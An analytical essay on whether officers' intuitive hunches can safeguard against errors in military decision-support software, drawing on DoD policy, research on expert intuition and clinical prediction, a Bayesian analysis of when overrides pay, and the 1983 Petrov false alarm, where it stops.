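# Human Intuition as a Safeguard Against Machine Error in Time-Pressured Military Decisions

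## What it means to override a machine's recommendation

A human override is a decision to act against a machine's recommendation, either by withholding an action it recommends or by taking one it recommends against. In air defence, for example, a warship's radar may detect an approaching aircraft that the ship's combat software labels hostile. The software recommends a missile launch, and the officer on watch has under a minute to decide whether to fire. The label seems wrong to her, though she cannot say why. She can override the software by holding fire, which risks a hit on the ship if the label is right, or follow it and risk shooting down an airliner if the label is wrong.

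Armed forces commonly point to that officer as protection against machine error. In June 2026 a US Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, spoke of "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How much protection she gives depends on her judgment in the seconds available, and she may have only a hunch that the recommendation is wrong. That hunch may come from expert intuition, a fast judgment based on recognising a familiar pattern, which the expert often cannot explain. Whether such a hunch is accurate enough to act on is partly a matter of psychology and partly of arithmetic, but the question needs to be clarified before either can help.

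### Advice that waits, and weapons that do not

The software in the example is a decision-support system, which processes sensor or intelligence data and offers an identification, a warning or a course of action for a person to accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a similar definition, in which such systems suggest solutions that "can either be accepted or rejected by a human expert". One of the paper's examples is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine data and identify targets. It operates over longer timescales than an air-defence console. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

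A weapon that fires unless someone stops it does more than recommend a target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator must select the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which need no further input to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track targets and cue them to the operator.

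If an officer runs out of time while puzzling over an odd track, a decision-support system leaves the shot unfired, but a supervised autonomous weapon fires. The same ship may carry both arrangements, since some weapon systems have autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and an operator can switch from taking advice to supervising a weapon by changing a setting. The boundary between the two is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Strictly speaking, the term "override" applies only to advice, but stopping a supervised weapon raises the same question about the person's judgment, with a harsher default.

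### The four outcomes

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow or reject it. The consequences of each combination depend on whether the machine advised her to fire or to hold fire.

| Outcome | Recommendation | Officer | If the advice was to fire | If the advice was to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Right | Follows | She engages an attacker | She leaves a friendly or civil aircraft alone |
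| Correct override | Wrong | Rejects | She spares a friendly or civil aircraft | She engages an attacker |
| Wrong acceptance | Wrong | Follows | She shoots down a friendly or civil aircraft | An attacker gets through |
| Wrong override | Right | Rejects | An attacker gets through | She shoots down a friendly or civil aircraft |

"Correct" and "wrong" describe whether a decision matches the facts, not how well the officer made it. An officer may have good reasons for rejecting a label that turns out to be right, and a careless officer may guess correctly.

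An operator needs fairly little evidence to veto a machine's recommendation to fire, because she only has to doubt that the track is hostile. To fire on a track that the machine has labelled friendly, she must believe both that the label is wrong and that the aircraft is hostile, since a mislabelled aircraft could be a neutral airliner. She may also be able to reverse a veto. If she holds fire for ten seconds and the aircraft turns towards the ship, she may still have time to shoot, whereas a missile in flight is hard to take back.

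Wrongly vetoing a machine's recommendation to fire can lead to the loss of a ship and its crew. The Department of Defense also guards against reading its safety rules as a general preference for restraint. It defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while forces still meet their objectives, not as reaching the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

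The two kinds of override also attract different blame. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people consistently judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equivalent. An officer who expects this has a reason to hold fire that is unrelated to the track on her screen, though a navy that has just lost a ship may judge her differently. The evidence, remedies and incentives differ so much between the two kinds of override that a good record of vetoes would be poor support for letting officers fire against advice.

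### Hunches, reasons and rules

Suppose the officer holds fire. She may have a hunch that the track looks wrong but be unable to say why. She may reason from known facts: an airliner took off from a nearby airport eleven minutes ago, the track is on its route, and it is climbing, whereas she would expect an attacker to descend. Her rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may shoot, may require a second source of identification she lacks. A moral limit can also stop her, if she will not fire into a busy civil air corridor whatever the odds.

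Only the hunch is intuition in the strict sense, and it needs a different test from explicit reasoning. Investigators can check the premises of explicit reasoning, at least afterwards, by finding out whether there was such a flight and whether the track was climbing. A hunch has no stated premises, so they can examine only its record, meaning how often people with that training, in that setting, have had that feeling when the machine was wrong and how often when it was not.

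An officer may override a machine because of a rule or a moral limit, whether or not the machine is wrong. For example, an officer whose orders require a second source before firing may refuse to fire without one and let a hostile aircraft pass. This is a wrong override in the table, even though she followed her orders. Such a case is little evidence for or against intuition.

In practice, officers often override a machine through a mix of intuition and explicit reasons. An officer may feel that a track looks wrong, check its altitude, and then report the altitude as her reason. Or she may notice the altitude first and give it more or less weight because of a feeling. Afterwards she may honestly remember the reasons and forget the feeling that made her look for them, or remember the feeling and forget the reasons if that makes a better story. A rough test is whether a colleague with the same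 facts but no such feeling would also have overridden the machine. If the altitude and the timetable would have been enough for the colleague, the override owes little to intuition and is weaker evidence for trusting hunches than it first appears.

### The safeguard argument

The case for treating the officer's hunch as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
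2. The feeling tracks real machine errors.
3. The person has the time and the authority to act on it.
4. The person's evidence is independent of the machine's.

The conclusion is that a person with the power to override makes the whole, machine and person together, more reliable.

Software errors are harder to notice when the software has already arranged what the operator sees. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They describe a targeting analyst who receives a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. The analyst can reject an entry on the list, but it is much harder to spot a candidate that the software misjudged and left off.

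The second premise requires the officer's unease to track the machine's errors. She must feel uneasy when a label is wrong and feel little unease when it is right, because a feeling that arises equally often in both cases is no use for telling them apart. If the machine is accurate, most of the labels she sees will be right.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the attitude and angle of attack needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who overrides it by hand makes a crash more likely. The flight manual therefore tells pilots to try to "remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely. Kahn argues more broadly that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, because putting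 a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. Catapult launches are a favourable case for the computer, however, because each poses much the same physical problem and no enemy is trying to deceive the software.

An officer may have time to override a machine's recommendation but lack the authority to do it alone. Getting a superior's permission can take so long that the officer is too late to act, even after correctly identifying the error.

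If the officer checks the hostile label against a second display fed by the same faulty radar, her check is not independent. The display will agree with the label, and she and the machine will make a correlated error, a mistake they share because both depend on the same bad data. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever part software played in choosing that target, an analyst who consulted the same records would have found the same label. Independence comes in degrees. If software misreads good radar data, an officer who looks at the same returns may see what it missed, but looking harder will seldom help her when the data themselves are wrong.

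The argument is about reliability, but people also want an officer in charge so that someone answers for the use of force. The official whom NOTUS quoted made this point too, placing responsibility with the operator and the chain of command and not "within the software itself". That position could still hold if officers' overrides were found to do more harm than good, though the officer would then be accountable without being a safeguard.

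### What official policy asks for

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The phrase has never been clearly defined, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 reissue did not change it.

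The Department of Defense requires an interface that a trained operator can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, three senior officials must verify that its interface, doctrine and training allow the required judgment. These rules give the operator an opportunity to judge but set no standard for how often she has to be right. The department also waives the senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided the weapons target equipment, not people. The supervisor has very little time to use a veto in those engagements.

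The directive applies only to weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover AI decision-support systems. They seem to be right about stand-alone software that ranks targets at a headquarters. The shipboard console is a less clear case, because the department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The January 2023 wording is the last confirmed version, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued the new text. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defense secretary to ask, among other things, how the update would prevent friendly fire arising from "targeting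 recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026).

Congress may also put the human-judgment phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in the draft defence bill completed on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require a means for operators to intervene, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS judged that the draft still did not detail what the human judgment would look like. The draft would also set up a repository of system failures and near misses. This could provide some of the missing records on hunches, though a log of machine failures would omit cases in which an officer rejected good advice.

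The United States has also drawn up a declaration of guidelines for other governments to endorse. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration. It is not legally binding, but it is broader than the directive because it covers decision-support systems of every kind. Under Paragraph G, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify.

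Nearly 60 states had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues, writing in May 2026, quote paragraph G in its 2023 wording. The paragraph mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. An officer trained only to distrust the machine would probably accept fewer wrong recommendations, but she might well override more correct ones.

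## Expert intuition and the conditions that make it accurate

Training can make an officer more suspicious of machines in general, but for her to single out a mistaken recommendation, something in the situation has to prompt her doubt. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave the standard account of how that happens, in which something in the scene jogs the expert's memory and she recognizes what she is looking at. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein accept this definition in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and liken a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill to anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

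Seen as pattern recognition, intuition is an ordinary ability with ordinary limits. People sometimes mistake strangers for friends, and they can't recognise a face they have never seen. Learning the patterns also takes a long time. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 of them, which take a strong player about ten years of serious play to learn.

### From recognition to action

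Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how people act on recognition without comparing options. Klein (1997) sets out the steps in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*. A fire commander, for example, notices cues such as the colour of the smoke and recognises a kind of fire he has met many times. He then knows what to expect next, which cues matter, which goals are realistic, and what action is typical. If the scene puzzles him, he first tries to work out what is going on. He then imagines carrying out the typical action. If it seems to work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he tries to fix it, and if he cannot, he considers the next most typical action. In the simplest and probably most common case, he acts without imagining the action first.

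*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a rescue in which a commander considered options one at a time by imagining how each would work. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a road sign after jumping from a highway overpass. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but he pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it from the front and saw that this would endanger both her and them. A rescue strap had the same drawback. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and he ordered one. But these belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slid out, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander had found a plausible option in less than a minute, but he had not foreseen its flaw, and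 he realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

The expectations in the model explain how a person can feel that something is wrong. In another incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement, and he credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that the mismatch itself was the cue, because in his experience heat, sound and the effect of water went together.

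An officer could become uneasy about a hostile label in the same way, if the track does not behave as attackers usually do. The firefighter knew he had misread the fire, but not what was actually happening. That was reason enough to leave the building, and similar unease may be reason enough to hold fire, though it is seldom enough to justify shooting at a track labelled friendly.

### What the field studies measured

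For the fireground report, researchers interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 challenging or unusual incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. They classed 127 (81%) as recognition, meaning that the officer saw what kind of situation it was and did what such situations call for. Recognition was less common at an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had handled. It accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere. The crews' inexperience with such fires is one likely reason, though they also had far more time to consult each other.

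Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, studied the commanding officers and tactical action officers of US cruisers with Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Most of the incidents they examined were real encounters with potentially hostile forces. According to Klein's summary, in 103 cases where officers had to work out what was happening, they matched the situation's features to a known type 87% of the time. In 12% they built a story to explain the evidence, for example that an aircraft on an erratic course was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. In several incidents such a story was the key part of the decision. For 78 decisions about what to do, the researchers estimated that officers made 78% without deliberate evaluation and 18% after mentally running through the action, and compared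 options in only 4%.

Both studies describe how people made decisions but do not establish whether those decisions were good. Klein and colleagues said explicitly that they were not assessing correctness, and they found some errors of judgment. The accounts came from memory, the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike. If anything, the high share of decisions made by recognition makes accuracy more important, because an officer who considers only one option cannot catch a mistake by comparing it with another.

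Chess provides better evidence of accuracy. Klein describes a test in which 16 skilled players looked at four positions and named the first move that came to mind. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, yet 41 of the players' 64 first choices were among those 20. Chess is an easier test of intuition because players can see the whole position. Nurses in neonatal intensive care face a problem closer to that of a warship's crew. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first say how. Interviewers eventually identified the cues the nurses were using. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

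Experienced naval officers did less well in simulators. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports tests in which officers mixed up similar track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept to their first view of a threat whatever they learned later. Accurate recognition depends on accurate information, so an officer who knows exactly what an attack looks like may still see one where there is none if she has attached the wrong altitude to the track.

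### Experts against formulas

Klein studied people whose colleagues regarded them as experts. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether such people could predict more accurately than a formula. In his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study.

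An early comparison, from 1943, tested college counsellors against an equation at predicting new students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both, along with interviews, further tests and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and siblings. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

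*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than professionals in predicting human health and behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's count, 63 of its 136 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the professional. Grove and Meehl hoped the eight exceptions would reveal a field where human judgment was superior, but found nothing obvious that they had in common. A professional's years of experience also made little difference.

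Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. People who see the same case twice often judge it differently. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians weighed patients' test scores, then tested the models and the clinicians on new cases. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on, presumably because they applied the clinicians' own weights consistently.

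This should worry an officer who prefers her own weighing of altitude, speed and heading to the software's. But most of the studies come from clinical psychology and medicine, where the cues are often weak. A formula also needs a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, as Kahneman and Klein point out, but an enemy has good reason to change those conditions.

### The broken-leg case

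Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation based on a professor's habits gives a high probability that he will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have influenced it. No sensible person would still rely on it, because the broken leg outweighs every factor it includes.

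Broken-leg cases can also arise in air defence. Software may label an aircraft hostile partly because it fails to answer identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query-and-reply system that aircraft use to show they are friendly. If the officer has heard over the radio that a returning helicopter's IFF equipment has failed, and the track is where the helicopter should be, she has evidence the software lacks that the aircraft is friendly.

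Most extra information is less decisive than a broken leg. In most of the studies in the meta-analysis, the professionals had all the information the formula had and more, but the extra facts seldom produced better predictions. Either few of those facts were as decisive as a broken leg, or the professionals gave too much weight to ones that were not. Meehl's example therefore justifies overriding a formula because of a rare, decisive fact, but not simply because someone knows something the formula does not include.

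The example also has little to do with intuition, since an officer who can name the broken leg has an explicit reason. An officer with only a hunch may have noticed a decisive fact that she cannot yet put into words, like the firefighter in the hot, quiet house, or she may have noticed nothing important, and the two can feel the same to her.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his career documenting experts with superb intuitions. They began their joint article expecting to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They had been studying different kinds of work.

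Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, since burning buildings give warning before they collapse and the commander soon finds out whether he was right. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because any public cue that predicted a share's price would already have moved it. A valid environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but her skill shows over time.

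This helps explain Meehl's results. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas clearly beat people in two different settings. One is where cues are weak, because a formula can find faint regularities and apply them consistently. The other is where the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Skilled human judgment has its best chance between these extremes, where cues are strong enough for a person to learn but the situation still varies.

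Skill tends to be narrower than a job title suggests, a pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. An officer with an excellent record of identifying aircraft may have no special ability to judge what their pilots intend.

Feeling certain is poor evidence that the two conditions are met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate just as well. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. A second display fed by the same faulty radar can therefore make an officer more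 confident but no more likely to be right.

Practice can even make intuition worse. In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it misleads. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

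In a military version, a crew might fire on a contact far out at sea, nobody recovers any wreckage, and the log records a hostile aircraft destroyed. If the contact was something else, the crew has learned to trust a mistaken judgment.

### Four military jobs

Kahneman and Klein list warfare beside poker as an activity with high validity despite its uncertainty. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College disagree, arguing in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* that war seldom offers regularity, repeated practice or clear feedback, and that genuine expert intuition for it is almost impossible to form outside long conflicts. Both positions treat war as one activity, but skill tends to be narrow, so it makes more sense to assess particular jobs by how often real cases occur, whether the outcome becomes known, and whether an enemy is manipulating the cues.

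A missile-warning officer watches satellite and radar data for ballistic missile launches. Her intuition about whether a signal looks like a rocket deserves some trust, because rockets go up fairly often, for tests and to put satellites into orbit, and she can become good at recognising a launch. She deserves very little trust on whether a war has begun, because there has never been a large nuclear attack and nobody has had any practice at recognising one. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm false in 1983, had no genuine attack to compare it with. Officers soon find out whether missiles arrive, but every warning of nuclear attack so far has been false. An officer who dismissed them all without looking at the data would have a perfect record. A real attacker might also try to blind or confuse the sensors, perhaps by a method that nobody had seen before.

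A ship's air-defence commander sees far more. Aircraft cross her screen every day, and most turn out to be harmless, so she has a good chance to learn what normal traffic looks like. Attacks are much rarer, though some crews have recently faced many of them. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) described the fighting off Yemen as an unprecedented test for the teams that run a ship's defences. The commander usually learns what a contact was when a missile hits or an airliner flies on, but less reliably when she has destroyed it.

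Reliable cues are harder for the commander to find. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) lists about twelve variables that bear on whether an aircraft is a threat, and few of them are decisive alone. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are warier of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft that slows down may be preparing to aim or may have an innocent reason. Pilots can also deceive the ship, for instance by jamming its radar. Meehl's formulas did well at combining many overlapping indicators like these, so the commander should hesitate to prefer her own judgment to the software's on an ordinary track. Her hunches are more promising when a track departs from a traffic pattern she has watched for months.

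An infantry leader on patrol can gain practice quickly. In a long campaign he may walk the same streets every day and learn when the market opens and where children play, so he notices when a street is unusually empty. If software recommends that street as the safest route, he may have good grounds for unease before he can explain it. But his feedback is uneven, because he finds out whether there was a bomb if he takes the route but may never know if he turns back, and the detour will feel like a success either way. The enemy also watches patrols and can change its methods once soldiers learn the signs. Hill and Gerras observe in War Room that the consequences of bad decisions in war are severe, which limits people's opportunities to learn from them. Survivors' accounts also give others distorted evidence, because soldiers whose hunches were wrong are less likely to be alive to describe them.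 A leader who moves to another district has to learn what is normal there.

A targeting analyst may review more cases in a week than a missile-warning officer sees in a career, but reviewing many cases does little to improve intuition without feedback on which judgments were right. Imagery taken after a strike can show that a building was destroyed, but it may not show who was inside or whether the building was ever a headquarters. Candidate targets that the analyst rejects may never be checked again. The enemy also hides real targets and builds decoys, and an analyst who is fooled by a decoy may count the decoy as a correct identification.

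Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which placed photo interpreters among the professions in which expertise develops and intelligence analysts among those in which experienced people perform poorly. Shanteau also found that static material favours good judgment. An analyst's feeling that a shape in an image is not a missile launcher could therefore deserve considerable trust, while her feeling that a man in a car is not a commander probably deserves much less, though she may be equally confident in both.

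### What simulators can supply

Simulators can, in principle, make up for the rarity of real attacks. A crew can face more attacks in a week of exercises than in years at sea, and an instructor can reveal what every track really was immediately afterwards. Kahneman and Klein credit fire commanders with learning from fires they have only imagined or discussed, as well as from those they have fought.

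But the designers of a simulator can include only the cues they know about. Some of the signs the neonatal nurses relied on were not yet in any textbook, so a simulated baby based on textbooks would have lacked them. The problem is worse when the cues depend on an enemy that keeps its methods secret, because a crew may become expert only at defeating the attacks its own side has imagined.

Exercises also make attacks seem more common than they are. Trainees expect an attack because that is the point of the session, whereas on a real watch almost every strange track is innocent. An officer who has learned from exercises that odd behaviour usually means a missile will expect the same at sea. Designers could correct this by including many hours in which nothing happens, but simulators would then lose much of the efficiency that makes them attractive.

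Some failings come from how navies train and are easier to fix. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that scripted exercises can hide a decline in technical competence. Crews also need to practise with the people they will fight beside. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had been back in the Red Sea for only three days when it fired on American jets. A senior Navy officer named a lack of renewed training with the carrier group as one factor.

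Simulators seem good at supplying repetition and prompt feedback, the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for accurate intuition. They do much less to meet the first, which is that the situation must offer stable signs to learn from. If real attacks have no such signs, or none that anyone has identified, practising on simulated attacks will increase officers' confidence more than their accuracy.

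### Practice at recognising the machine's errors

An officer could meet both conditions for judging aircraft and still be poor at telling when the ship's computer has mislabelled a track. The computer might swap the identities of two aircraft when their paths cross, or rely on an old flight schedule. Someone who has seen such errors many times may learn when to doubt a label. The studies of firefighters, nurses and Aegis officers are about how people judge situations, so they are only indirect evidence that people can learn to recognise a machine's errors.

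The officer has few chances to learn to spot the software's errors if the software is good. Suppose it mislabels one track in a thousand, and she sees a hundred tracks on each watch. She will meet an error about once every ten watches, and she will learn from it only if someone finds out what the track really was and tells her. Many errors will concern distant tracks that nobody follows up. The navy may also install an update that removes the faults she has learned to spot and introduces others. Filipoff notes that frequent upgrades to combat systems already force crews to retrain.

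Navies could create this practice deliberately. Crews could replay recorded tracks that the software mislabelled, mixed with a much larger number that it labelled correctly, and learn the right answer after each decision. The correctly labelled tracks are essential, because a session made up mostly of errors would teach officers to override too often. Instructors would also need to score both wrong labels accepted and correct labels rejected, so that an officer who rejected every doubtful label could not pass as an expert.

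Without such practice, an officer may still have good grounds for disagreeing with the machine. A veteran who has watched airliners for twenty years may recognise one in a track the software has labelled hostile, and she may well be right. But whether she or the software is more likely to be mistaken depends on how often each is wrong about similar tracks.

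## How accurate a hunch must be, with two famous successes

An officer who has a hunch that a machine's recommendation is wrong needs to know how often such hunches are right. That depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of wrong recommendations that give her a hunch, and *f* the share of correct ones that do. Her hunches are useful when *h* is high and *f* is low.

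### The chance that the machine is wrong

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and the officer has a hunch about 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and she has a hunch about 30 of them. The other 950 are right, but she has a hunch about 95 of those too. That makes 125 hunches, of which 30, or 24%, point to a real error. In general:

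Chance that the machine is wrong, given a hunch = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The values 0.6 and 0.1 are only illustrations, and a navy would have to test its own officers to find the real ones.

Now suppose the navy installs better software, which is right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, only 10 are wrong, and the officer has a hunch about 6 of them. She also has a hunch about 99 of the 990 correct ones. Now only 6 of her 105 hunches are right, or about 6%. Her judgment is as good as before, but she has fewer errors to find and slightly more correct recommendations to doubt.

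If she acted on every hunch, she would increase the number of errors in both cases. With the 95% software, she would correct 30 errors and introduce 95, so the total would rise from 50 to 115. With the 99% software, the total would rise from 10 to 103, and the ship would make the right decision only about 90% of the time.

With the 95% software, the odds that a given label is wrong are 1 to 19. A hunch multiplies those odds by *h* divided by *f*, which is 6 here, so they become 6 to 19. The multiplier must exceed 19 for the label to be more likely wrong than right. With the 99% software it must exceed 99, so an officer who still notices 60% of the errors must have false hunches about no more than six in every thousand correct labels.

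She can improve the ratio by acting only on her strongest feelings, but then she misses more errors. Suppose she has a strong feeling about 20% of the software's errors and 0.2% of its correct labels. With the software that is 99% accurate, just over half of her overrides would be right, but she would miss 80% of the errors.

### What the mistakes cost

An officer can be right to override a machine that is probably correct if wrongly accepting its advice would do much more harm than wrongly overriding it. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong. If she follows the advice, her expected loss is *p* times the harm from a wrong acceptance. If she overrides it, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the harm from a wrong override. Overriding therefore has the lower expected loss when a wrong acceptance would do more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much harm as a wrong override.

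| Machine is right | Chance it is wrong, given a hunch | How many times costlier a wrong acceptance must be for an override to pay | Highest *f* at which half of all hunches are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 60% | 0.67 | 15% |
| 95% | 24% | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 5.7% | 16.5 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% | 166.5 | 0.06% |

All four rows assume that *h* is 0.6, and the two middle columns also assume that *f* is 0.1. The better the machine, the better the hunch has to be, unless the stakes are very unequal.

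How much worse one error is than the other depends partly on what the aircraft would be if the label were wrong. Suppose the software advises the officer to fire and she wrongly holds back. If one in four attackers that get through hits the ship, and a hit kills 40 people, each wrong override causes an average of ten deaths. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 250 people aboard, a wrong acceptance would kill 25 times as many, and a hunch justifies holding fire even against the 99% software. If it could only be a friendly jet with a crew of two, a wrong acceptance would kill a fifth as many, and the same hunch does not justify holding fire against any of the machines in the table. Counting lives leaves out a lot, including the loss of the ship to the fleet, but it shows why an officer might reasonably act on a hunch beneath a civil air route and ignore it a hundred miles away.

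A hunch that is right 6% of the time is usually too weak to justify overriding the software, but it may justify a second look. If the officer can spare five seconds to check the track's altitude, the reading may be much better evidence than her hunch.

### The error rate for this kind of alert

In the formula, *e* has to be the machine's error rate for the kind of alert the officer is facing. Using its overall error rate gives a misleading answer, because the two rates can differ greatly for rare events.

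A warning system that scans for missile launches once a minute and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 scans would produce about five false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1% a year, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. The system would be right on 99.999% of scans, but about 99.8% of its alarms would be false.

Any facts the officer can name also belong in *e*. If she knows an airliner is due on a certain route, she should start from the error rate for hostile labels on that route at that hour, then ask what her hunch adds. If the hunch comes only from half-remembering the same airliner, it adds nothing, and she would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

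### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

The most famous human override of a military machine took place shortly after midnight at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south-west of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. The centre received data from the Oko ("eye") early-warning satellites, which watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Soviet ground radars could give the country's leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

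He had good reason to be wary of the equipment. Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the armed forces had formally accepted it only nine months earlier. In an earlier history of the warning system, Podvig found that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. But the political situation made an attack seem more plausible. Three weeks before, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

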